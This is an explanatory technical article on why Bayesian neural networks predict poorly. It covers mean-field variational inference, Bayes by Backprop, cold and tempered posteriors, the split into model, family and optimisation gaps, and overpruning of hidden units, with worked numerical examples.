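# Why Bayesian neural networks perform poorly: simple posteriors, poor optimisation and cold posteriors

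## What a Bayesian neural network is, and two explanations for its poor results

A Bayesian neural network learns a probability distribution over its weights. The weights are the adjustable numbers, often millions of them, that turn an input such as an image into an output such as a probability for each possible label. Ordinary training produces a single setting of the weights that fits the training data well, usually by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error on a small batch of examples. Many different settings fit the same data about equally well, but they can disagree about an input unlike anything in the training set. A Bayesian network averages the predictions from all these settings.

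Three distributions define the method. The prior, p(w), is the distribution over the weights w before the data, and most practitioners choose a Gaussian centred on zero. The likelihood, p(D | w), is the probability that a network with weights w gives to the labels in the training data D. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the distribution over weights after the data:

p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

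To predict the label y of a new input x, the network averages its outputs over the posterior. The result is the predictive distribution:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

In practice, a program draws several weight settings, runs the network once with each, and averages the outputs. If three draws give probabilities of 0.95, 0.6 and 0.25 that an image shows a cat, the averaged prediction is 0.6, which is far less confident than the first network's 0.95.

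That is the main attraction. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arbel, Pitas and colleagues, 2023) lists overconfidence among the defects that limit ordinary networks in safety-critical uses. *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (Wenzel, Roth and colleagues, 2020) also gives three general reasons to expect the average to predict better than any single network: proofs for several simpler models, long experience with averaged predictions in classical statistics, and the good results of averaging several separately trained networks.

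The posterior is hard to compute because its denominator, p(D), is an integral of p(D | w) p(w) over every possible setting of the weights. A small network for recognising handwritten digits may have 500,000 weights. Trying just two values for each would take 2^500,000 evaluations, and the network is too nonlinear for the integral to have a formula. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) points out that the posterior also tends to have many separate peaks. Sampling methods such as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) can draw weights from the posterior without computing p(D), but few users have enough computing power for them, so nearly everyone else uses an approximation.

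### Fitting a simple distribution to the posterior

Variational inference approximates the posterior by the closest member of a chosen set of distributions, the variational family. The measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions q and p over the weights,

KL(q ‖ p) = E_q[ log q(w) − log p(w) ]

where E_q stands for the average over weights drawn from q. The divergence is zero when q and p are the same and positive otherwise. Setting p to the posterior and substituting Bayes' rule gives an identity on which the whole method depends:

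log p(D) = ELBO(q) + KL(q ‖ p(w | D))

ELBO(q) = E_q[ log p(D | w) ] − KL(q ‖ p(w))

The left-hand side of the first line does not depend on q, so any rise in the ELBO lowers the divergence from the posterior by the same amount, even though nobody can compute that divergence or p(D). ELBO stands for evidence lower bound. The evidence is p(D), and the ELBO cannot exceed log p(D) because a KL divergence is never negative. The first part of the ELBO, the expected log-likelihood, rewards fitting the data, and the second part, the KL term, penalises moving away from the prior.

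The usual family is the mean-field Gaussian, in which every weight has its own independent Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ. It only doubles the number of quantities to learn. If the prior is a Gaussian with mean zero and variance s, each weight adds

½ [ (μ² + σ²)/s − 1 + log(s/σ²) ]

to the KL term. A weight that stays at the prior adds nothing. With s = 1, a weight held at μ = 1 with σ = 0.1 adds about 2.3. In a network of 500,000 weights, holding all of them that tightly would cost about 1.15 million, while guessing at random among ten digits on 50,000 training images gives a log-likelihood of only about −115,000. The best-scoring mean-field Gaussian can thus afford to pin down only a fraction of such a network's weights.

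Treating the weights as independent can also distort the uncertainty of predictions. Suppose that the true posterior of two weights is Gaussian, with variance 1 for each weight and a correlation of 0.9. The closest mean-field Gaussian gives each weight a variance of 1 − 0.9², or 0.19. The sum and the difference of the weights then both have a variance of 0.38, but the true variances are 3.8 for the sum and 0.2 for the difference. The approximation therefore greatly understates the uncertainty of a prediction that depends on the sum, and overstates it for one that depends on the difference.

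### One step of Bayes by Backprop

*Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues, 2015) introduced Bayes by Backprop, the standard way to fit a mean-field Gaussian. The algorithm stores two numbers per weight, μ and ρ, and computes the standard deviation as σ = log(1 + exp(ρ)) so that it is always positive. One training step runs as follows.

1. Draw noise: for every weight, take a random number ε from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1.
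2. Form the weights: w = μ + σε. With μ = 0.5, σ = 0.1 and ε = 1.2, the weight is 0.62.
3. Compute the loss at those weights: f = log q(w) − log p(w) − log p(D | w). Averaged over many draws, f is the ELBO with its sign reversed.
4. Update the means and variances: find the gradient of f with respect to each μ and ρ, multiply it by the learning rate, and subtract the result.

The second step makes the fourth possible because all the randomness is now in ε. That makes w a smooth function of μ and σ, so backpropagation, the routine that computes gradients in ordinary networks, works unchanged.

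For a Gaussian prior of variance s the gradients take a simple form. Write g for the gradient of −log p(D | w) with respect to one weight, which is what ordinary training uses. Then the gradient for μ is g + w/s, and the gradient for σ is (g + w/s)ε − 1/σ, which the chain rule converts into a gradient for ρ. The means therefore follow ordinary training with weight decay (a steady pull towards zero), except that the program measures the gradient at randomly shifted weights. For the standard deviations, the −1/σ widens the distribution at every step, and the rest narrows it on average, more strongly where the loss curves more sharply. The two balance when

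1/σ² = 1/s + (average curvature of the loss)

A weight whose exact value matters ends up with a small σ, and a weight with no effect on the output returns to the prior variance, as one would want. But this holds on average over many draws. A training step commonly uses a single draw, in which every weight has moved at once, so the individual gradients are noisy.

In practice, training also uses small batches of data, so the KL term has to be divided among them. Blundell and colleagues gave the early batches of each pass a larger share than the late ones. Because the shares add up to one, this doesn't change the overall objective. Multiplying the whole KL term by a number below 1 does change it, and so changes which distribution scores best.

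The original results already showed some signs of poor performance. Blundell and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 400, 800 or 1,200 units on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. With a plain Gaussian prior, Bayes by Backprop misclassified 1.82%, 1.99% and 2.04% of the test digits as the layers grew, against 1.83%, 1.84% and 1.88% for plain SGD. With a prior that mixed a wide Gaussian and a very narrow one, the errors fell to between 1.32% and 1.36%, about the same as with dropout, a common non-Bayesian technique that randomly switches off units during training. Both sets of runs used the same family and algorithm, so the prior alone made a difference of up to 0.7 percentage points. When they deleted the 95% of weights with the smallest ratio of mean to standard deviation from one trained network, its error rose only from 1.24% to 1.29%. This fits the arithmetic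 above on how few weights can be specified precisely when maximising the ELBO.

### Cold and tempered posteriors

Many practitioners who wanted good predictions from Bayesian networks have ended up changing the posterior itself. They do it with a temperature, T, which sharpens the posterior when it is below 1 and spreads it when it is above 1. At T = 1 the posterior is the ordinary Bayesian one. There are two versions:

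Cold posterior: p(w | D) ∝ [ p(D | w) p(w) ]^(1/T)

Tempered posterior: p(w | D) ∝ p(D | w)^(1/T) p(w)

The cold posterior raises both the likelihood and the prior to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, whereas the tempered posterior raises only the likelihood. In both, a temperature of 1/10 has the same effect on the likelihood as including every training example ten times, which Wenzel and colleagues call overcounting the data.

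Tempering is the usual choice in variational inference because it needs only a small change to the ELBO. For the tempered posterior, the quantity to maximise is (1/T) E_q[ log p(D | w) ] − KL(q ‖ p(w)). Multiplying by T, which does not move the maximum, gives

E_q[ log p(D | w) ] − T · KL(q ‖ p(w))

so a temperature below 1 shrinks the KL term. Wenzel and colleagues found published variational work with KL weights ranging from 1/2 down to 1/100,000, sometimes in the form of an adjustment for data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images).

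Aitchison (2020) showed in *A Statistical Theory of Cold Posteriors in Deep Neural Networks* that cold and tempered posteriors are nearly the same when the prior is Gaussian. A prior with variance s is proportional to exp(−w²/(2s)). Raising it to the power 1/T gives exp(−w²/(2Ts)), a Gaussian with variance Ts. A cold posterior with temperature T and prior variance s is therefore the same as a tempered posterior with temperature T and prior variance Ts. At T = 0.01 and s = 1, the cold posterior effectively has a prior with standard deviation 0.1.

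Two experiments with the same stated prior and temperature can therefore have different target distributions if one uses a cold posterior and the other a tempered one. Converting between the two is less simple for other priors. A Student-t prior has heavier tails than a Gaussian, and raising its density to the power 1/T makes the tails lighter as well as narrowing the distribution, so cooling also changes the kind of prior being tested.

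The cold posterior effect is the observation that a network predicts better at some temperature T below 1 than at T = 1. This should not happen if the prior and likelihood are right and the inference is exact, so Wenzel and colleagues name all three as possible sources of the problem. *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020) instead treats the benefit of a lower temperature as unsurprising, because the model is known to be only roughly right.

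### Scoring the predictions

Accuracy is the share of test examples for which the most probable label is correct, regardless of how high its predicted probability was. Two other measures take the predicted probabilities into account. The negative log-likelihood is the average of −log p(y | x, D) over the true labels y of held-out examples. An example adds 0.11 to the sum if its true label had a predicted probability of 0.9, and 4.6 if that probability was 0.01, so confident mistakes raise the average sharply.

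*Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?* (Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) explains that, with enough test data, the negative log-likelihood equals a constant plus the KL divergence from the true distribution of labels to the predictive distribution. The constant is the same for every method, so methods differ in score only by how much they differ in this KL divergence.

Calibration error measures how far a network's stated confidence is from its rate of correct answers. The usual version groups predictions by confidence, takes the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the differences, weighted by group size. If a network is 80% confident on a group of images and gets 70% of them right, the difference for that group is 0.1. Arbel and colleagues warn that a classifier that ignores its input and always predicts the overall frequency of each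 class has a calibration error of zero. So calibration error is of little use unless accuracy or negative log-likelihood is reported alongside it.

### The record, and what might explain it

Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024) report in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* that, before their own method, the popular variational methods did not easily perform well even on moderately sized problems. None could accurately train a large language model from scratch with about as much computation as Adam, the standard optimiser for large networks. Researchers had blamed noisy gradients, the temperature and the lack of a good prior, and several theoretical papers had questioned whether the approach could ever work. Many had come to believe that a Bayesian network must give up accuracy to get good uncertainty estimates.

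Fadel, Roy and colleagues (2025) were also critical in *VIKING*, describing "unstable training, poor predictive power, and subpar calibration". Their complaint is mainly about mean-field approximations in large networks, and it is harsher than the literature as a whole supports. Arbel and colleagues, who cover sampling and other methods as well as variational ones, found inconsistent gains in accuracy but considered calibration the one measure on which Bayesian and similar methods consistently beat ordinary networks.

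One explanation is that the family of approximate posteriors is too simple. Large networks have many more weights than they need, and different settings can compute exactly the same function. For example, take a network with two weights, f(x) = w₁ · ReLU(w₂x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. Multiplying w₂ by any positive number and dividing w₁ by the same number leaves f unchanged. If the data (with positive x) require the product of the weights to be about 4, then the pairs (1, 4), (2, 2) and (4, 1) all fit, and the posterior lies along a curve through them. A mean-field Gaussian, which treats the weights as independent, cannot match this shape. Centred on (2, 2) with a standard deviation of 1, it will often produce pairs near (3, 3) or (1, 1), whose products are 9 and 1. It can avoid such draws only by becoming so narrow that it leaves out most of the good solutions. If this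 explanation is right, no amount of training will fix the poor results of a mean-field Gaussian.

Shen and colleagues blame the optimisation. The variational objective has twice as many parameters as the ordinary one, and its expected log-likelihood adds noise on top of the noise from small batches. Earlier work nevertheless usually applied plain SGD to μ and σ as if they were ordinary weights. On this account, the mean-field Gaussian is good enough but earlier work fitted it badly, so they keep it and replace the optimiser with IVON (Improved Variational Online Newton).

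The two explanations are compatible but not completely separate, because a family of approximate posteriors might contain an excellent approximation and still make it very hard to find. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) has one chapter on the predictions that a family can represent and another on how the choice of family affects optimisation.

### Three gaps and a test

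Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, state two conditions for an approximation to succeed. The approximating family must contain a good approximation to the posterior, and the method must then select it. The posterior itself may also predict poorly, so the shortfall of any Bayesian network can be split into three gaps.

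| Gap | What it compares | What could close it |
|---|---|---|
| Model gap | The true posterior with the best possible prediction | A better prior or likelihood, or better data |
| Family gap | The best member of the family with the true posterior | A richer family |
| Optimisation gap | The fitted distribution with that best member | A better optimiser, or longer training |

"Best member" here means the one with the highest ELBO. A family may contain a distribution that predicts very well but has a lower ELBO than one that predicts badly. A perfect optimiser would then return the one that predicts badly, and under this definition the failure counts against the family and the objective together, not the optimiser.

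The last two gaps add up when we measure divergence from the posterior. The fitted distribution's divergence equals the best member's divergence plus the ELBO that the optimiser failed to gain, and neither quantity can be negative. The three gaps also add up to the total shortfall when we measure the quality of predictions, but then only the model gap is guaranteed not to be negative. The other two can be negative because a worse approximation to the posterior can predict better than a closer one, or than the posterior itself. A negative gap can then offset a positive one and hide it.

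Deshpande and colleagues built an example in which this happens. They generated 100 points around a straight line, with noise that grew from left to right, and fitted a linear model that wrongly assumed constant noise of variance 1. A mean-field Gaussian matched the exact posterior almost perfectly. They then gradually inflated its variances, which made the approximation worse but raised its log-likelihood on 10,000 test points. The extra spread in the line made up for the noise that the model had left out. The exact posterior put the slope between 0.63 and 1.07 with 95% probability, while the version that predicted best put it between −0.29 and 1.99, a range too wide to show whether the line rises or falls. Predictive performance is therefore weak evidence of how well an approximation matches the posterior.

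A fair test of the two explanations has to change one gap and keep the others fixed. We can do this by training the same network with two optimisers, using the same dataset, prior and variational family, and T = 1. Both runs then have the same posterior and the same best member of the family, so the difference between their ELBOs measures exactly how much closer one run gets to the posterior. If poor optimisation was the problem, the run with the higher ELBO should also predict better on held-out data. If the family was the problem, the run with the higher ELBO need not predict better, and may predict worse, because its fit is closer to a distribution that predicts poorly. Foong and colleagues prove a limit for small networks that follows from the family alone, so, as they point out, no improvement to the optimiser, the regulariser or the prior can remove it.

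Comparing optimisers requires measuring both the ELBO and the quality of the predictions. If an optimiser improves predictions without raising the ELBO, it may have helped by stopping short of the best member of the variational family, much as early stopping helps ordinary networks. That would be evidence against the family. A failure to improve is less informative than a success, because nobody knows the highest ELBO a large network can reach, and both optimisers may be far below it.

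The test also can't distinguish a bad family from a bad model. If better training does not help, the family is at fault if the exact posterior would predict well, but the model is at fault if the exact posterior would predict just as badly. Finding out requires a problem small enough to solve exactly, or samples from something close to the true posterior. Changing the temperature does not identify the cause by itself, because it changes the posterior that the method approximates, and therefore all three gaps.

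## Linear regression, where nothing is left to the optimiser

In linear regression, unlike in large networks, we can compare the approximate predictions with the exact ones. The exact posterior and the mean-field Gaussian with the highest ELBO both have formulas, so no training is needed and the optimisation gap is zero. Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) analyse this case in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, and also assume that the prior and the noise variance are the true ones, which removes the model gap. Any remaining difference between the approximate and exact predictions comes from the mean-field Gaussian family.

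The usual complaint that mean-field Gaussians are overconfident applies to their weights but not always to their predictions. Margossian and Saul (2023) proved in *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off* that, when the posterior is Gaussian, the best mean-field approximation never gives a weight too much variance, and gives at least one weight too little unless the weights are independent. Odgers and colleagues agree about the weights but show that, on inputs like those in the training data, a mean-field Gaussian's predictions are on average too uncertain. A lower temperature can then improve them, so a cold posterior effect can appear even when nothing is wrong with the model.

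### Why the mean is exact and the variances are not

In the model, a label y is a weighted sum of P inputs plus Gaussian noise of variance v. The prior gives every weight an independent Gaussian with mean zero and variance s. If X holds the training inputs, one row per example, and Y the labels, the posterior is a Gaussian with

Λ = XᵀX / v + I / s

m = Λ⁻¹ XᵀY / v

Here m is the mean and Λ is the precision matrix, the inverse of the covariance matrix. The first term of Λ is the information from the data, and the second comes from the prior (I is the identity matrix). For a mean-field Gaussian with means μ and variances σᵢ², the KL divergence to this posterior is

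½ (μ − m)ᵀ Λ (μ − m) + ½ Σᵢ ( Λᵢᵢ σᵢ² − log σᵢ² ) + constant

The means appear only in the first part, which is zero at μ = m and positive everywhere else. The best mean-field Gaussian therefore has exactly the right mean, and its average prediction is right at every input. Setting the derivative with respect to each variance to zero gives σᵢ² = 1/Λᵢᵢ. Bayes by Backprop would reach this same balance after perfect training, where the curvature of the loss is the sum of the squared values of input i, divided by v.

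Describing the posterior by its eigenvectors shows what this does to the variances. These are perpendicular directions in weight space along which the posterior varies independently, and the eigenvalue δₖ is the variance along direction k. In these terms,

1/σᵢ² = Σₖ cᵢₖ / δₖ

where cᵢₖ is the squared cosine of the angle between the axis of weight i and direction k. For each weight these shares add up to 1. The fitted variance is thus a weighted harmonic mean of the eigenvalues, which is the reciprocal of an average of reciprocals.

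The true variance of weight i is the ordinary mean of the same eigenvalues with the same shares. A harmonic mean never exceeds the ordinary mean, so the fitted variance of a single weight is never too large. But a harmonic mean also can't fall below the smallest eigenvalue, so in the direction where the exact posterior is narrowest, the mean-field Gaussian is at least as wide as the exact posterior and usually wider. Because the prior here is the same for all weights, this is the direction in which the training inputs vary most.

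### Two inputs that are always equal

Suppose two inputs are equal in every example. The prior precision (1/s) and the noise variance are both 1, and the squares of each input add up to 10 over the training set. The data determine only the sum of the two weights, because raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount changes no prediction. The posterior precision matrix has 11 on the diagonal and 10 off it. Its eigenvalues are 21 in the direction along the data, where both weights rise together, and 1 in the direction across it. The exact posterior variances are therefore 1/21 along the data and 1 across it.

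Each weight's axis lies at 45 degrees to both directions, so the shares are one half each and the fitted precision is ½ × 21 + ½ × 1 = 11. The mean-field Gaussian is therefore round, with a variance of 1/11 in every direction. This is nearly twice the correct variance along the data and one eleventh of the correct variance across it. A cold posterior multiplies the fitted variances by T, so T = 11/21, or about 0.52, gives the right variance along the data.

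With 1,024 inputs that are always equal, and the exact variance along the data kept at 1/21, the other 1,023 directions stay at the prior variance of 1. The average precision is (21 + 1,023)/1,024, or about 1.02, so the mean-field variance is about 0.98 in every direction. On inputs like the training data, the model's predictions are almost as uncertain as they were before training. A temperature of about 0.05 corrects this.

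| Inputs | Direction | Exact variance | Mean-field variance | Correcting temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Along the data | 0.048 | 0.091 | 0.52 |
| 2 | Across the data | 1 | 0.091 | 11 |
| 1,024 | Along the data | 0.048 | 0.98 | 0.049 |
| 1,024 | Across the data | 1 | 0.98 | 1.02 |

Looking at the weights one at a time would not reveal the problem. With 1,024 inputs, each weight has a true variance of 0.999 and a fitted variance of 0.981. The KL divergence per weight is 0.008, down from 0.44 with two inputs, but the error along the data has grown from a factor of 1.9 to 20.6. The exact posterior is narrow along the data because of very slight correlations among all 1,024 weights, and the approximation drops all of these correlations.

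The same Gaussian cooled to T = 0.049 is in the family and predicts well on such inputs. But cooling also shrinks the variance in the 1,023 directions where it was nearly right, which lowers the ELBO by about 1,060. An optimiser that maximises the ELBO will therefore not converge to the cooled Gaussian, so the poor predictions result from the family and the objective together.

Odgers and colleagues state that the mean-field predictive variance approaches that of the prior as the number of inputs grows. This limit holds only if the total information along the data stays fixed, as it does above, where the squared values of each of the 1,024 inputs sum to 0.02. If each input kept its original sum of 10, the mean-field variance would stay at 1/11 while the exact variance along the data fell to 1/10,241. The mean-field variance would then be 931 times too large, but the predictions would not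 return to the prior.

Odgers and colleagues also simulated both sizes, with 2 and 1,024 inputs that are always equal, and averaged the negative log-likelihood on test data over 10,000 repetitions. In both cases cooling improved the score until the mean-field predictions matched the exact ones, and further cooling made it worse. With 1,024 inputs, the mean-field Gaussian at T = 1 did far worse than a point estimate, which is a single setting of the weights with no uncertainty. The numbers in the table show why. For a test input of length 1 along the data, replacing the exact posterior with the point estimate adds about 0.0006 to the expected negative log-likelihood, while replacing it with the mean-field Gaussian adds about 0.08. Setting the temperature too low therefore harms predictions much less here than setting it too high.

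### Test points that resemble the training data

Real inputs are rarely exact copies of one another. The main theorem of Odgers and colleagues covers any training set, provided that the inputs average zero and the prior gives all weights the same variance. If test points have the same distribution as the observed training inputs, the expected predictive variance of the best mean-field Gaussian is at least as large as that of the exact posterior. The proof gives the size of the excess:

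average excess = v/(sN) × (total true variance of the weights − total fitted variance)

where N is the number of training examples. The bracket can't be negative, because the fitted variance of each weight is never too large. So the familiar underestimate in the weights and the less familiar overestimate in the predictions are the same quantity, up to a constant factor. In the example with two inputs, the weights' true variances add up to 1.05 and their fitted variances to 0.18, a shortfall of 0.87. The predictive variances on the training examples add up to 1.82 instead of 0.95, an excess of 0.87.

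A second result explains why many dimensions make things worse. Odgers and colleagues prove that the ratio of mean-field variance to exact variance, averaged over the eigenvectors of the exact posterior covariance, is always exactly 1, though they say they have no intuitive explanation for this. If the approximation is too narrow in a thousand directions that the data don't constrain, it must be too wide in the few remaining directions, by enough to bring the average back to 1.

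The theorem concerns an average, so mean-field can still be overconfident at some test points. Suppose four directions have precisions of 21, 5, 1 and 1, and each weight's axis is equally aligned with all four. The fitted variance is then 1/7 in every direction. This is three times too large along the first direction, but already too small along the second, which the data also inform and where the variance should be 1/5. Cooling to T = 1/3 corrects the variance along the first direction but lowers it to 1/21 along the second. A single temperature corrects every test point like the training inputs only when those inputs all lie along one line. In their conference slides, Odgers and colleagues therefore describe a cold posterior as a partial correction.

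### Cold, tempered and warm posteriors

A cold posterior leaves the mean where it was. Multiplying out the formula for m gives

m = ( XᵀX + (v/s) I )⁻¹ XᵀY

so the mean depends on the noise variance and the prior variance only through their ratio. Cooling turns v into Tv and s into Ts, so the ratio does not change and the only effect is to multiply every variance by T.

A tempered posterior changes v to Tv but not s, so the ratio falls. This weakens the prior's pull towards zero and moves the mean towards the ordinary least-squares fit. *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* (Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference for exact posteriors. Its cold fit has the same slope as the ordinary Bayesian fit, while its tempered fit has a different slope.

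With two equal inputs, the exact posterior mean for the sum of the weights is 20/21, or 95.2%, of the least-squares value. Tempering to T = 0.5 would correct the mean-field variance along the data, but it would also move the mean to 97.6%. With 1,024 inputs, the tempered posterior would need T = 1/1,024, which removes nearly all of the prior's influence. Multiplying the prior variance s by T as well, following Aitchison's conversion, avoids the shift in the mean.

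Odgers and colleagues prefer the cold posterior because they want to match the exact Bayesian prediction. When the cold posterior effect comes from the labels, data augmentation or the prior instead, they recommend tempering.

Predictions for inputs unlike the training data can need a temperature above 1. The exact posterior keeps the full variance of the prior in any direction that the data don't constrain. The mean-field Gaussian can't do this while also narrowing along the data, because every weight contributes to both directions. With two input dimensions, its variance perpendicular to the data is therefore 11 times too small. Odgers and colleagues tested inputs in this perpendicular direction (half the entries +1 and half −1), and found that raising the temperature above 1 improved the predictions with two dimensions. With 1,024 dimensions the best temperature was about 1, because the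 fitted variance perpendicular to the data was already close to that of the prior.

### Curves, real data and two small networks

The same formulas apply to curved relationships if fixed functions of the inputs replace the inputs. Odgers and colleagues used bell-shaped functions centred at different points to fit the sinc function, a wave that dies away on both sides of zero. They made the bell-shaped functions wide compared with the spacing of the data, so neighbouring functions overlapped and the transformed inputs were strongly correlated. The exact posterior gave almost the same predictions with 16 functions as with 1,024. The mean-field Gaussian matched the exact posterior well with 16 functions. With 1,024, its uncertainty bands were far too wide around the training data, but cooling narrowed them.

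For real data they took regression problems from the UCI repository, a public collection of datasets, and used 500 bell-shaped functions. They sorted each dataset by one feature and held out part of the range as test points unlike the training data, then divided the rest at random into training and ordinary test points. For each of 15 splits they searched a grid of 100 temperatures for the one that brought the mean-field predictions closest to the exact ones, using several measures of distance, including KL divergence in both directions. The best temperature for the training and ordinary test points was below 1 on every dataset and measure. It was always higher for the test points unlike the training data, and often above 1.

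These results show that the effect does not depend on artificially duplicated inputs. The target was always the exact posterior, which may be wrong on real data, so the results do not establish how much cooling improves predictions of the actual labels.

In the last experiment, Odgers and colleagues used IVON to train two neural networks on points from a sine curve. Both were two layers deep, one with 16 units per layer and the other with 512. The means of both fitted the data reasonably well, but the larger network had much wider uncertainty bands where the training data lay, as the linear theory predicts. They call this result preliminary, and it is weaker evidence than the rest because there is no exact posterior to compare the bands with and IVON may not have reached the best mean-field Gaussian.

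### From linear models to deep networks

There is reason to expect some of this to carry over to neural networks. *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization* (Immer, Korzepa and Bauer, 2020) explains that a standard approximation to the curvature of the loss turns a network into a linear model near a trained setting of its weights. The inputs to this linear model are the gradients of the output with respect to each weight. A large network has far too many of these inputs for the data to determine all their coefficients. Odgers and colleagues point out that the loss of a trained network is nearly flat in most directions and steep in a few, which is when the linear theory predicts the largest errors.

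But a linear approximation is accurate only near the point where it was made. If a mean-field Gaussian has nearly the variance of the prior, most of its draws will be far from that point, so the approximation fails where the predicted effect is largest. The mean is also not guaranteed to be exact in a network, because when the output is nonlinear in the weights, the best mean depends on how widely the weights vary around it. In very wide networks, the best-scoring mean-field Gaussian can fail to fit the data at all, as the next section shows.

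Even in linear regression, the mean of a mean-field Gaussian is exact only while the prior and the noise variance stay fixed. In *Occam's Razor is Only as Sharp as Your ELBO*, Harvey, Pleiss and Hughes (2026) choose the noise variance and the overall scale of the signal by maximising the ELBO. The resulting noise estimate is the average squared error plus the average predictive variance, both on the training data. A mean-field Gaussian overstates this predictive variance, so the noise estimate is too high and the estimated signal too weak. The next fit is then too close to zero, and its training error is higher than that of the exact posterior.

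Harvey and colleagues prove that this happens within a single round of updates, even when the round starts from the best possible values. They also prove it for a richer family that adds a limited number of correlations to the independent variances. In *Learning Hyperparameters via a Data-Emphasized Variational Objective*, Harvey, Petrov and Hughes (2025) found the same underfitting in image and text classifiers. To remedy it, they multiply the log-likelihood by the number of weights divided by the number of examples, which amounts to setting the temperature to the inverse of that ratio.

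In the linear model, sufficient cooling always recovers the point estimate, so a mean-field Gaussian with a well-chosen temperature should never do worse than ordinary training. In image classifiers, Cheng and colleagues found a pronounced cold posterior effect for mean-field methods, and they offer the linear result as one possible explanation. But those methods remained the weakest in the comparison even at their best temperatures, though some competitors were ensembles, which can beat any single network, and the search for good training settings was small. Excess variance around a correct mean is still unlikely to fully explain their poor performance, because cooling would have removed it. Odgers and colleagues offer the extension to deep learning only as a conjecture.

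## Networks whose best-scoring posterior ignores the data

In linear regression, a mean-field Gaussian gets only the variances wrong, but in a network with a hidden layer it can get the mean wrong too. Trippe and Turner (2018), in *Overpruning in Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, fitted a mean-field Gaussian to the Boston Housing data, which has 506 records of house prices with 13 inputs each. Their network had one hidden layer of 50 units with the tanh activation, an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1. The ELBO improved throughout training, but the negative log-likelihood of the predictions fell at first, then rose and settled at a higher value on both the training and test data. Worse predictions on both are a sign of underfitting, since an overfitted network gets better on its training data while it gets worse on the test data.

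By the end of training, 39 of the 50 hidden units did almost nothing. Their output weights were close to zero with little uncertainty, and the posteriors over all their incoming weights had returned to the prior. The other 11 units fitted the data. Trippe and Turner call this overpruning.

A noisy optimiser might have got stuck in a poor solution, so they also ran an experiment in which they knew the true weights. They drew the weights of a 50-unit network from the prior and used the network to generate 5, 25 or 100 noisy data points. Then they started the mean-field Gaussian at the true weights, with small variances. Many units still switched off as the variances grew, even though the model was correct and the starting point was very good. The fitted functions were reduced to a few steps, each the tanh curve of one unit that was still active. Fewer units switched off when there were more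 data.

Poor optimisation alone can't easily explain these results. Training began next to a solution that predicts well and moved away from it, and in the Boston run the predictions got worse while the ELBO improved. A stronger optimiser would move further in the same direction. But the experiments don't prove that the best mean-field Gaussian predicts badly, because training may have missed a good solution with an even higher ELBO. Ruling that out requires a theorem, which exists for some wide networks.

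### Why switching a unit off raises the ELBO

A hidden unit in the Boston network has 13 incoming weights, a bias and an output weight. Suppose the prior variance is 1 and the posterior gives each of these 15 parameters a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Each then adds about 2.3 to the KL term, or 35 in total. If the output weight has a mean of zero instead, with the same standard deviation, the incoming weights and bias no longer affect the output. They can return to the prior, where they add nothing to the KL term, and the whole unit adds only 1.8. Keeping the unit active is therefore worthwhile only if it raises the expected log-likelihood by about 33, which is unlikely with only a few data points.

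Returning the output weight to the prior too would reduce the KL term to zero, but the unit would then add random noise to every prediction. Fixing this one weight near zero removes most of the noise while adding little to the KL term. Trippe and Turner point out that it also, perversely, makes the approximation more accurate. When the output weight is zero, the data carry no information about the incoming weights, so their exact posterior is the prior, which a mean-field Gaussian matches perfectly. But the exact posterior does not concentrate the output weight near zero, and with few data it leaves most output weights very uncertain.

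The switched-off units also do some harm. In *Collapsed Variational Bounds for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021), Tomczak, Swaroop and colleagues trained a 50-unit network on 200 of the Boston records and then deleted its units one at a time, starting with those closest to the prior. Deleting the unused units lowered the negative log-likelihood on test data, and only the last four units were modelling the data. The other units had output weights that were not exactly zero, so each of them added a little noise to the predictions. A larger network has more such units and therefore more noise.

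### Richer families that predict worse

Trippe and Turner compared three families of approximate posteriors on six small regression datasets. The first gives every weight a fixed variance and learns only the means. The second, the mean-field family, also learns the variances, and the third adds correlations between all the weights in a layer. Each family contains the one before it, so for the same prior its best ELBO is at least as high. The table gives the negative log-likelihood on test data, where lower is better.

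| Dataset | Fixed variances | Mean-field | Correlated within layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 2.54 | 2.62 | 2.89 |
| Concrete | 3.07 | 3.00 | 3.24 |
| Energy | 0.58 | 0.57 | 1.16 |
| Power | 2.78 | 2.79 | 2.83 |
| Wine | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Yacht | 0.70 | 1.00 | 2.26 |

The richest family came last on every dataset, though only just on wine. Overpruning is one way this can happen. When variances are fixed, the incoming weights of a switched-off unit can't widen to the prior to lower the KL term, so switching the unit off improves the ELBO much less. A richer family has more ways to raise the ELBO, and some of them make predictions worse.

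Other factors may explain part of the difference. The fixed-variance and mean-field runs used a technique that reduces gradient noise, which was not available for the correlated family, so poorer optimisation may explain some of that family's large deficit. Trippe and Turner also chose the fixed variances by their performance on held-out data, but used the ELBO to set the variances in the other two families. The comparison between the first two columns is therefore partly between two ways of choosing variances. On these datasets, choosing a few variances by predictive performance worked about as well as, or better than, choosing all of them by the ELBO.

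### Units that can swap places

The network's symmetry also pushes the weights towards zero. Swapping two hidden units, along with all their weights, leaves the function unchanged. A layer of 50 units has 50! orderings, or about 3 × 10⁶⁴, and the exact posterior contains a copy of every peak for each ordering, while a single Gaussian can cover only one copy.

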